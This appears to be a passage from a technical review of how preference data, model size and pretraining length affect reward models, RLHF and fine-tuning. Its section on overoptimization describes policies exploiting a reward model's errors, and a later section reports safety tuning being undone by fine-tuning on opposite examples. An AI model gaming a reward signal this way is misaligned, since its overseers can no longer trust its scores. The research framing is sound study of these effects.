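Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public preference datasets. On all four, the 7-billion-parameter models gained the least accuracy from each doubling of the data. Among the datasets, SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, gave the highest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model.

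However, each size came from a different model family. The smallest model was from OPT, the middle one was TinyLlama, and the largest were two versions of Llama 2. TinyLlama had trained on 3 trillion tokens, more than Llama 2, so the amount and quality of pretraining both varied. One of the Llama 2 models had already been through RLHF, partly on one of the four datasets, although it showed the same pattern on datasets published after its release. If the 7-billion-parameter models started with higher accuracy, they were also closer to the limit set by disagreement between labellers.

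Another experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that small models need clearer examples. They compared random pairs of answers with an equal number of pairs whose answers differed more in content. The pairs with greater differences often improved the 350-million-parameter model's accuracy but made little difference to the larger models.

A larger dataset can also fail to help outside its own subject. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered scores. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF could do better than 140,000 from Anthropic's conversation dataset. A small gain from doubling the data may therefore mean that the comparisons cover the wrong subjects.

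Using a model to supply the judgements removes disagreement between labellers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as correct. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than guessing. With more, all of them improved. The larger ones generally improved faster, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues saw.

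The minimum of 2,000 comparisons was not caused by too few training updates, a recurring concern in the SFT experiments. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. Larger reward models did not get past the minimum much earlier, which would mean that they need almost as many comparisons as smaller models to reach that point. Gao and colleagues warn, though, that this finding about model size conflicts with other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

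The two studies' results might differ because their reward models had different amounts of room to improve. Gao and colleagues' judge always gave the same verdict on the same pair, so their reward models could keep getting closer to matching it. In Shen and colleagues' data, inconsistent labels lowered the maximum achievable accuracy, and the strongest models would approach that limit first. The mathematics results for SFT fit the same explanation.

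### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested much larger amounts of data. They built 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the same learning rate and batch size. The effect of more data depended on both the size of the model and the kind of judgement:

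| What the reward model has to do | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot deliberately flawed answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Pick the correct answer | No improvement on any test | Improves on some tests, worsens on others | Improves on all tests |
| Match the tastes of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

For correct answers, the gain from more preference data therefore grew with model size. This is plausible, because a model that can't tell whether a piece of code works will not learn to do so from votes on other questions. The finding also limits how far Shen and colleagues' result applies to larger models, since their largest had only 7 billion parameters.

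The last row is harder to interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues think style partly explains the result. Early in training, their reward model was right about 82% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter. More training raised the second figure while the first stayed steady. Larger models and models trained on more data relied less on length, which lowers their scores on a test whose judges favor longer answers. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three tests of taste, but more training data still didn't improve the results.

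Small models trained with DPO show a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and related methods, reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

### Public votes as a substitute for labelled comparisons

Training on votes can also prepare a reward model to learn from a smaller set of careful judgements. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called *preference-model pretraining* between ordinary pretraining and training on the target comparisons. In this stage, the model learns from millions of pairs taken from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, an article before vandalism counts as better than the vandalised version. The researchers then trained the model on small datasets about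 summaries, commonsense story endings and ethics.

With 500 pairs from the target dataset, the extra stage considerably improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less. Teaching the model to label single texts as good or bad also worked better than teaching it to rank them, by about 5 points of accuracy at 500 pairs and 2 at 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a ranking learned from one source may have to be unlearned for another.

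The WorldPM team used its 15 million votes in the same way and then trained the models on three datasets of labelled comparisons. The figures below are average accuracies across the eight tests of picking correct answers.

| Labelled comparisons | 7B | 7B after votes | 72B | 72B after votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| About 100,000 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
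| About 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

Without the votes, the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 comparisons to match the smaller model trained on 800,000, so a tenfold increase in size cut the comparisons needed by a factor of eight. With the votes, it outperformed the smaller model using 7,000 comparisons, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. The votes also count as data, but developers do not have to pay labellers for them.

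The larger model also gained more between the first row and the last, 8.4 points against 5.1. When the models were trained on the votes first, they gained about the same, 4.0 and 4.1 points, because the votes had helped the larger model most when it had few labelled comparisons. The three datasets differ in subject and labelling as well as size, so these gains can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. Comparisons within a row do not have this problem.

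Askell and colleagues also compared preference data with plain examples. They trained one set of models to imitate the better answers and another to tell better answers from worse ones. When quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, the models trained on comparisons were more accurate, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. When an answer was simply right or wrong, the two sets performed about equally. Comparisons may therefore be the better data to collect for a large base model when the task has no single correct answer.

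### From the reward model to the policy

Better accuracy in a reward model is useful only if the policy improves. Gao and colleagues followed the policy's true score, according to their 6-billion-parameter judge, as it trained against a smaller reward model. The true score first rose and then fell, because the policy moved towards answers that the reward model overrated. They call this *overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the score followed

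R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from its starting model's. With 90,000 comparisons, α was about the same for reward models of every size, so the differences between sizes came from β.

The score peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where it equals β · e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. A small decrease in β therefore lets the policy train for longer and reach a noticeably higher score. Larger reward models produced higher true scores, so developers can get more from the same comparisons by enlarging the reward model alone. The same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's choices are used in place of the true score.

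Gao and colleagues found no comparably neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge, and they trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. The improvement in the policy's true score was roughly proportional to

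√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. If K is the smaller of the two, the policy has not moved far enough to use what the reward model knows. If log M is smaller, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization.

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times the data increases the improvement by only about 25%. Doubling the data from 100,000 comparisons adds about 3%. Aouad and colleagues explain this by comparing it to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement takes many more draws than the last.

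This form fitted well at all three reward model sizes. The theoretical upper limit behind it depends on the number of comparisons and not on model size, but the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other and that nothing is known about answers that do not appear in a comparison. A pretrained model can apply what it learned from one set of answers to others, as the WorldPM results show. The law is therefore good evidence that returns to data are slow, but it does little to show that the gains from larger models are limited.

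### Small policies with feedback and large ones without

Preference data can outweigh a large difference in policy size. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' own writers. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback. They preferred the summary from a model ten times as large, trained only on example summaries, 43% of the time. Longer summaries explain part of the difference, since adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by about 5 points.

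InstructGPT beat a base model more than a hundred times its size, a more extreme result than the summarisation one, but that comparison also includes the effect of SFT on the small model. The summarisation result better isolates the effect of preference data, because both models had already learned from example summaries.

Despite these two results, large policies stayed ahead of small ones that received the same feedback. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy clearly beat their 1.3-billion one. Bai and colleagues compared RLHF policies of many sizes with models trained to behave as if they had seen a long prompt describing a good assistant. Crowdworkers' ratings rose with size along roughly parallel lines for both groups, so RLHF improved small and large policies by about the same amount.

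The size of the reward model also affected the small policies. Bai and colleagues trained one set of policies against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and another against reward models the same size as the policies. Policies trained against the small reward models eventually did poorly when a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model scored them. Shrinking both models therefore hurts performance in two ways, and keeping the reward model large can recover some of the loss. Results from size-matched pairs also exaggerate the effect of policy size, because the reward model changes too.

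### A cost for small models and a bonus for large ones

Bai and colleagues then used tests of knowledge, commonsense, trivia and story completion to check whether RLHF changed abilities that the feedback did not directly concern. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score of the smaller models but raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. They call the loss an *alignment tax* and the gain an *alignment bonus*. With worked examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF, so RLHF probably helped them respond to the question format rather than teaching them new knowledge.

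The model size at which preference training stopped lowering test scores and began raising them may not be a general minimum. Almost all the feedback concerned answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which made the reward model less reliable on the quite different answers of small ones. Small policies were also harder to train stably. The tests listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The size threshold for instruction tuning in the first FLAN experiments moved once researchers changed the data, and this one might too.

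RLHF also helped the large models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the gain grew with size. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better at resisting deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers only if they had been trained with RLHF. Similarly, larger GPT-3 models produced less toxic text than smaller ones only after being tuned on 80 questions and answers.

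### Why larger policies gained less on reasoning tests

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policy models gained less from RLHF. They trained GLM models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The average gain fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy model to 1.9 for the largest.

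Hou and colleagues suspect that larger policies gain less because reward models are inaccurate. The reward model clearly affects the gains. With four sampled answers per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy gained an average of 2.8 points on these tests under a reward model of its own size and 4.5 under the 32-billion one. With sixteen answers, the gains were 3.9 and 4.8. But larger policies also gained less when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the explanation can't only be that reward models are smaller than their policies. A reward model of that size can still be inaccurate if its training data are poor. On a test of general conversation, the 9-billion-parameter reward model produced a better policy than the 32-billion one, possibly because the larger model had fitted noise in people's preferences.

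Gao and colleagues' results count against another possibility, that larger policies are quicker to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger policy again gained less. Yet both policies reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly identical for both.

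Having less room to improve on the tests doesn't seem to fully explain the larger policy's smaller gain either. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 32% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. That lead over the smaller policy is improbably large, so RLHF probably removed a smaller share of the larger policy's errors as well.

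A stronger starting point could still reduce the gain, because good answers are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time when the answers came from the team's earliest models. Its accuracy fell to 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and to 67% on answers from RLHF policies. A large policy that already writes good answers would therefore get a less reliable signal from the same reward model.

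If this is the reason, newer comparisons should help, and Bai and colleagues found that they do. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with about 44,000 comparisons each, the first using only comparisons from the earliest models and the second drawing equally on all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The low gain of large policies may therefore result from old comparisons, and developers could raise it with the same amount of data, as long as the data come from models as good as the one in training.

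This may also explain why Bai and colleagues saw similar gains at every size while Hou and colleagues did not. Most of Bai and colleagues' comparisons came from models as large as their largest policy, which put the small policies at a disadvantage. Hou and colleagues trained their reward model on answers from a 9-billion-parameter chat model as well as larger ones. The two teams also measured different things, since people can prefer a clearer or more polite answer that is no more correct. Comparing policy sizes on problems where a program checks the answer would remove the reward model's errors, so any remaining difference would have to come from the policies.

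Hou and colleagues did not vary the amount of preference data across policy sizes, so the drop in total gain from 4.4 to 1.9 points does not show what additional comparisons would add. With more reinforcement learning prompts at a fixed policy size, scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept climbing. Adding data for the reward model helped more, especially when it included new questions. With 11,000 mathematics questions and up to 40 solutions to each, the reward model did better when the same number of training solutions covered more questions.

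## Longer pretraining at a fixed size

The larger models in the comparisons so far had often trained on more text as well. To isolate the effect of the amount of text, researchers take checkpoints saved during one pretraining run, tune each on the same data and compare the results. The checkpoints have the same size, architecture, tokenizer and source of text, but differ in how many tokens they were pretrained on.

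Most of these studies do not vary the number of tuning examples, so they measure only the score at a fixed amount of data, as did the experiments that gave one dataset to several model sizes.

Checkpoints also differ in learning rate, because developers usually lower it during pretraining, often almost to zero.

### Improvements that only tuning reveals

Sun and Dredze (*Amuro & Char*, 2024) tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. For some tasks, such as summarising news articles, they tuned on 6,000 examples of the task. They also tuned each checkpoint on general instructions from Tülu 2 and tested it on questions about science, commonsense and short passages. Every test prompt included four worked examples, before and after tuning.

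On some tests, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off, and tuning added little at any checkpoint. One was HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. On other tests, the base model never improved, but tuning helped at every checkpoint. These included MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows how many points tuning added on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

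| Pretraining steps | Tests the base model had learned | Tests it had not learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Finished model | −0.5 | 29.0 |

On MNLI, the finished base model chose the right label 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After tuning on 6,000 examples, it was right 79% of the time. Earlier checkpoints also scored no better than guessing before tuning, but after tuning on the same examples they were less accurate than the finished model. Longer pretraining had therefore improved the model in a way that did not show up in tests of the base model.

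The total gain from tuning grew with pretraining on these tests. In conversation, where base models of all sizes also start badly, the gain probably grows with model size too. Most of the growth with pretraining came in the first half of the run. The later differences are probably noise, since the last numbered checkpoint and the finished model differ by 2.6 points. Sun and Dredze suggest that a developer with a small budget could stop pretraining early and tune, though they tested checkpoints of only one small model.

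The tuning data may partly explain the contrast between the two kinds of test. Sun and Dredze tuned on MNLI examples for MNLI, but on general instructions for HellaSwag, and the model may have learned little from those that was relevant to HellaSwag. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general instructions did help on BoolQ.

Longer pretraining also made the tuned models less dependent on prompt format. Models tuned from early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt had the same layout as the tuning examples. Those tuned from later checkpoints did about as well when the prompt gave the task as an ordinary instruction, which is closer to how people use an assistant.

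### When longer pretraining lowers the score

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that the score after tuning can eventually fall as pretraining gets longer. They tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations collected by Bai and colleagues, and chose the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. After tuning, however, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a test of school science. Overall, it performed about as well after tuning as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

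Springer and colleagues use the term *catastrophic overtraining* to mean that, beyond some number of tokens, further pretraining makes a model worse after tuning. They saw this in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, with both Anthropic-HH and Tülu data. When they instead tuned the model to answer questions about images, its score on that task did not fall, but its scores on some unrelated tests did.

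A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not show the harm from longer pretraining. This could mean that larger models are less vulnerable, or that this one had not trained for long enough. The smaller model had seen about 2,500 tokens per parameter at 2.5 trillion tokens, while the larger one had seen only about 430 at 3 trillion. If that ratio determines when the harm begins, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, is already close to that ratio.

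Some of these checkpoints may also have done badly because their pretraining was unfinished. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided this problem by pretraining a separate model on each amount of text and completing the learning-rate decay each time. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, trained each on the same additional 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and then tuned each on 100,000 mathematics examples. They scored each model on its most common answer among 16 samples per problem. Accuracy rose from about 8% with 20 billion tokens to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. On average, each doubling added about 3.5 points up to 80 billion tokens and about 1 point beyond that.

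On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the same measure fell slightly, from 25.6% at 160 billion tokens to 24.8% at 320 billion. These models were pretrained on at most 320 general tokens per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B had received when its scores began to fall. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that longer pretraining has diminishing returns than that it does harm.

Qi and colleagues also found that a larger model needed enough pretraining before its size helped. When both models were pretrained on 80 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model got 11.3% of the mathematics problems right after SFT with a single answer per problem, slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter model's 12.1%. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model got 22.0% and the smaller one 12.8%.

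### Why the same change does more damage

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to *progressive sensitivity*, meaning that a parameter change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining. They first showed this without tuning, by adding random noise to the parameters of small models. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text (a measure of prediction error) more in models with more pretraining.

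Longer pretraining lowers the base model's perplexity but increases the damage from any later change. Suppose that the base model's perplexity falls from 30 to 26 and then to 25 as pretraining gets longer, while adding noise to the model raises it by 1, 2 and then 4. The perplexity after the noise is then 31, 28 and 29, so the last stretch of pretraining improves the base model but makes the altered one worse. With more noise, the altered model's perplexity starts to rise earlier in pretraining.

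Tuning, which also changes the parameters, had a similar effect. Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then tuned them on tasks including mathematics, code and sentiment classification. At a fixed tuning learning rate, more pretraining led to more damage. At higher learning rates, the damage was worse and appeared after less pretraining.

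A lower tuning learning rate limits the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the task. Springer and colleagues tested whether choosing the rate well would solve the problem, using the rate that gave the best result on each tuning task. Even with these rates, very long pretraining of the 30-million-parameter models eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks, and on the tuning task for two. Longer pretraining is thus more likely to harm a model's general abilities than to stop it from learning the tuning task.

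They also proved a version of the result for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Learning feature n, which has strength σ_n, lowers the loss by σ_n². If someone then adds noise of size γ to the parameters, each learned feature adds at least 2dγ²σ_n to the loss, where d is the number of dimensions. Learning a feature therefore does net harm when σ_n is smaller than 2dγ². Features learned early in pretraining are strong enough to be worth the added sensitivity to noise, but later ones may not be.

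In the same network, harm from tuning is inevitable if the new task differs enough from pretraining and nothing limits changes to the parameters. Penalizing those changes delays the harm but worsens the fit to the new task. The proof shows that the problem can arise from learning itself, but real language models are far more complicated than this network.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested whether small disturbances during tuning lead to very different final models. In language models, longer pretraining did not consistently reduce this instability, and sometimes increased it.

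### Is the harm avoidable?

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the sensitivity to the falling learning rate rather than to the amount of text. Their argument depends on *sharpness*, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from a minimum. In plain gradient descent, each step near a minimum multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the sharpness. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the maximum sharpness at which training can settle.

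A low learning rate late in pretraining therefore lets the model move into a sharper region, where the same tuning step does more damage. Language models are trained with more complicated methods than plain gradient descent, so Rofin and colleagues checked whether the prediction held for them. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

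For two of the models they examined, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, the loss of general abilities also jumped at that point. If more pretraining text were enough to cause the harm, the harm should have grown during the constant phase too.

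This would also help explain why the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline. Its pretraining run covered 4 trillion tokens, according to Sun and Dredze, so its learning rate was probably still falling at 3 trillion. OLMo-1B was near the end of its run when its tuned scores declined.

Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to fit into this account. All of them ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining were still more sensitive. The schedule could still be responsible, because a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. Their schedule keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of each run, or about 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest and 26 billion in the longest. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and does not prove that the falling learning rate is the cause.

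Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the schedule more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with either a constant or a falling learning rate, then tuned them all on Tülu 3 data, trying many tuning rates for each. At 8 billion parameters, the constant-rate model scored 0.8 points below the best falling-rate model before tuning and 1.1 points above the best one after tuning. At 1 billion, it scored 1.7 points lower before tuning and 0.3 points higher after.

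Models pretrained at a constant learning rate also performed better after tuning in runs of 2 trillion tokens. These experiments suggest that developers can avoid at least some of the harm, though the gains are small. They compare schedules for the same amount of text, so they don't show whether longer pretraining at a constant rate would keep improving the tuned model indefinitely.

Other pretraining settings also matter, and the base model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best one to tune. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a pretraining loss of 2.609 at the usual weight decay of 0.1 and a slightly worse 2.621 at 0.3, but the model trained at 0.3 did better after tuning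 on reasoning tasks.

Han and colleagues' result suggests that some of the difficulty of tuning a model comes from choices developers can change. It doesn't show that higher weight decay prevents overtraining, because they didn't follow a model to the point where more pretraining text lowered its tuned score. They also warn that in very large or heavily pretrained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than being easier to tune.

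Developers can also reduce the harm from overtraining after pretraining ends. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to OLMo-1B checkpoints, tuning them on Anthropic-HH and Tülu data. Switching gradually from the pretraining objective to the tuning one reduced the harm, and so did mixing some pretraining text into the tuning data. Both methods kept performance on the tuning task high, but neither removed the harm entirely.

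### Whether tuned behaviour lasts

Pretraining may also affect how long tuned behaviour lasts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The tuned behaviour at first disappeared faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in later TinyLlama checkpoints (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues see this as a tendency to return to what the model learned in pretraining. But the reversal is also tuning, so a model that learns quickly from a few examples might learn the opposite quickly too. Developers may be able to make the behaviour last longer by including some of the tuning data in the pretraining text. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 135-million-parameter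 models pretrained this way kept more of the behaviour through later tuning.

### Varying the checkpoint and the number of examples

Barnett varied both the checkpoint and the number of examples in his transfer gap experiments, but he measured loss on text. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B on different fractions of the available examples for MMLU and GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

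With little pretraining, a checkpoint stayed near chance even after tuning. More tuning data allowed weaker checkpoints to rise above it. Snell and colleagues described the pattern with

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, D is the number of tuning examples and B is the score of a model that has not learned the task. E(D) is the highest pretraining loss at which D examples are enough to raise the score above B. It grows with the amount of data according to

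E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants.

Longer pretraining lowers L, so the model needs a smaller E(D), and therefore fewer examples, to reach the same score. The results thus support the claim that longer pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, at least for getting a model above chance on one task.

However, the formula implies that all checkpoints past the threshold gain equally from the same doubling of the data. More examples add nothing until E(D) reaches L. Once the score is above B, increasing the examples from D₁ to D₂ adds A · (E(D₂) − E(D₁)) points, which doesn't depend on L. The gains are equal because the formula uses a single slope, A, for every checkpoint and amount of data. Snell and colleagues chose the formula to locate the threshold, not to predict scores far above it, so it is weak evidence about the gain per doubling in capable models.

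They also compared checkpoints of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters after tuning on the full datasets. Models with the same pretraining loss had similar scores whatever their size, so a small model could match a larger one if it was pretrained for longer and reached the same loss. However, Han and colleagues found that models with different pretraining settings can have similar losses and still differ after tuning.

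Qi and colleagues varied the number of SFT examples from 50,000 to 400,000 for only one base model, which had 1 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of general pretraining. Its mathematics scores rose with every increase, while its scores on other reasoning tasks fluctuated and sometimes fell. With only one base model, these results can't show whether longer pretraining changes the gain from doubling the SFT examples. Snell and colleagues tuned on single tasks, so it is also unclear whether a model pretrained for longer needs fewer conversations to become a good assistant.

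## How small an adjustment a base model needs

The number of tuning examples a base model needs depends on which examples researchers choose and how they train on them. Some researchers therefore measure the size of the change to the model, in trained parameters or bits. If a base model already contains most of an assistant's behaviour, a small change should be enough to bring it out.

The size of a change affects how many examples are needed to find it. A change that takes 10 bits to describe is one of 2^10, or 1,024, possible changes. A well-chosen example with a yes-or-no answer can rule out half of the remaining candidates, so ten such examples could in principle identify the right one. But ordinary training adjusts the parameters step by step rather than working through a list of candidates, and it may need thousands of examples to find a change that fits in a few bytes.

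### Tuning in fewer directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers they had to train to tune a model. Instead of adjusting every parameter separately, they trained a short list of d numbers, v, and used a fixed random projection P to spread its effect over the whole model:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

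θ₀ denotes the pretrained parameters and θ the tuned ones. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest d at which tuning reaches 90% of the score from full tuning. For example, if full tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

The size of the adjustment needed was measured for BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models of similar design, on two tasks, MRPC and QQP. In both, the model judges whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000.

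| Model | Approximate parameters | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 207 | 774 |

The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa needed fewer trained parameters than the smaller ones. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, needed fewer than BERT at each size. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and tested it every 10,000 updates. The number of trained parameters it needed, called the intrinsic dimension, fell throughout the run. Intrinsic dimension also tended to fall with model size across a wider set of released models, although these differed in pretraining method.

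Setting the target at 90% of full tuning's accuracy makes the results look more impressive than they are. In about 68% of MRPC's validation pairs, the two sentences have the same meaning, so a model that always answers yes scores 68%. If full tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the target is 81%, so training 207 numbers has to add only 13 points to that baseline, compared with 22 for full tuning.

Aghajanyan and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee that links a model's intrinsic dimension, d, to the number of training examples, m. The gap between the model's error on new examples and its error on the training examples is at most on the order of √(d/m). A model with a quarter of the intrinsic dimension therefore needs a quarter of the examples for the same guarantee.

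The guarantee is too loose to predict how many examples a model needs. If each trained number takes 16 bits, a standard version of the formula limits the gap between training and test accuracy to about √(16 · d · ln 2 / 2m), where d is the count of trained numbers and m is the count of training examples. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, that limit is 56 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a yes-or-no task. The experiments don't show how many examples are needed either, because every model trained on the full dataset.

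### A learned prompt

Prompt tuning, one of the methods in the translation experiments, trains only the lists of numbers that represent a few artificial tokens placed before the text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) compared it with full tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using T5 models of 77 million to 11 billion parameters.

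The small models did much worse with prompt tuning than with full tuning, but the gap shrank as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, a prompt of 100 artificial tokens has 409,600 trained numbers, or 0.004% of the model's parameters.

The largest model also did well with one artificial token, while most of the smaller ones needed more, with little further benefit beyond 20. Each token contains more numbers in a larger model, so the adjustments differ less in size than in token count. One token takes 4,096 numbers in the largest model, and 20 tokens take 10,240 in the smallest, so the largest model needed an adjustment about 2.5 times smaller.

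Even a small change could take a lot of training. Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for up to 30,000 updates in batches of 32. For BoolQ's 9,427 questions, that is up to about 100 passes over the data. They did not vary the number of examples, so the results don't show whether the largest model needed fewer.

The kind of pretraining mattered too. T5's original pretraining taught it to fill in gaps in text, not to continue ordinary text. Without extra pretraining on continuation, some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. The 11-billion-parameter model worked well with or without it. A larger model may therefore need a smaller adjustment partly because it handles an unfamiliar format better.

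### The shortest program that reaches a score

Trained numbers, prompts and examples are hard to compare directly. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put them on one scale. They define *task complexity*, given a base model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with that model's help:

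C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters and P the program. The model itself doesn't count towards the length.

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the team looked for short ones, each of which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs stored a prompt, some stored training examples and code to tune the model on them, and others stored the parameters of a trained LoRA adapter. The team measured the length of stored text after the model itself had compressed it. A token the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

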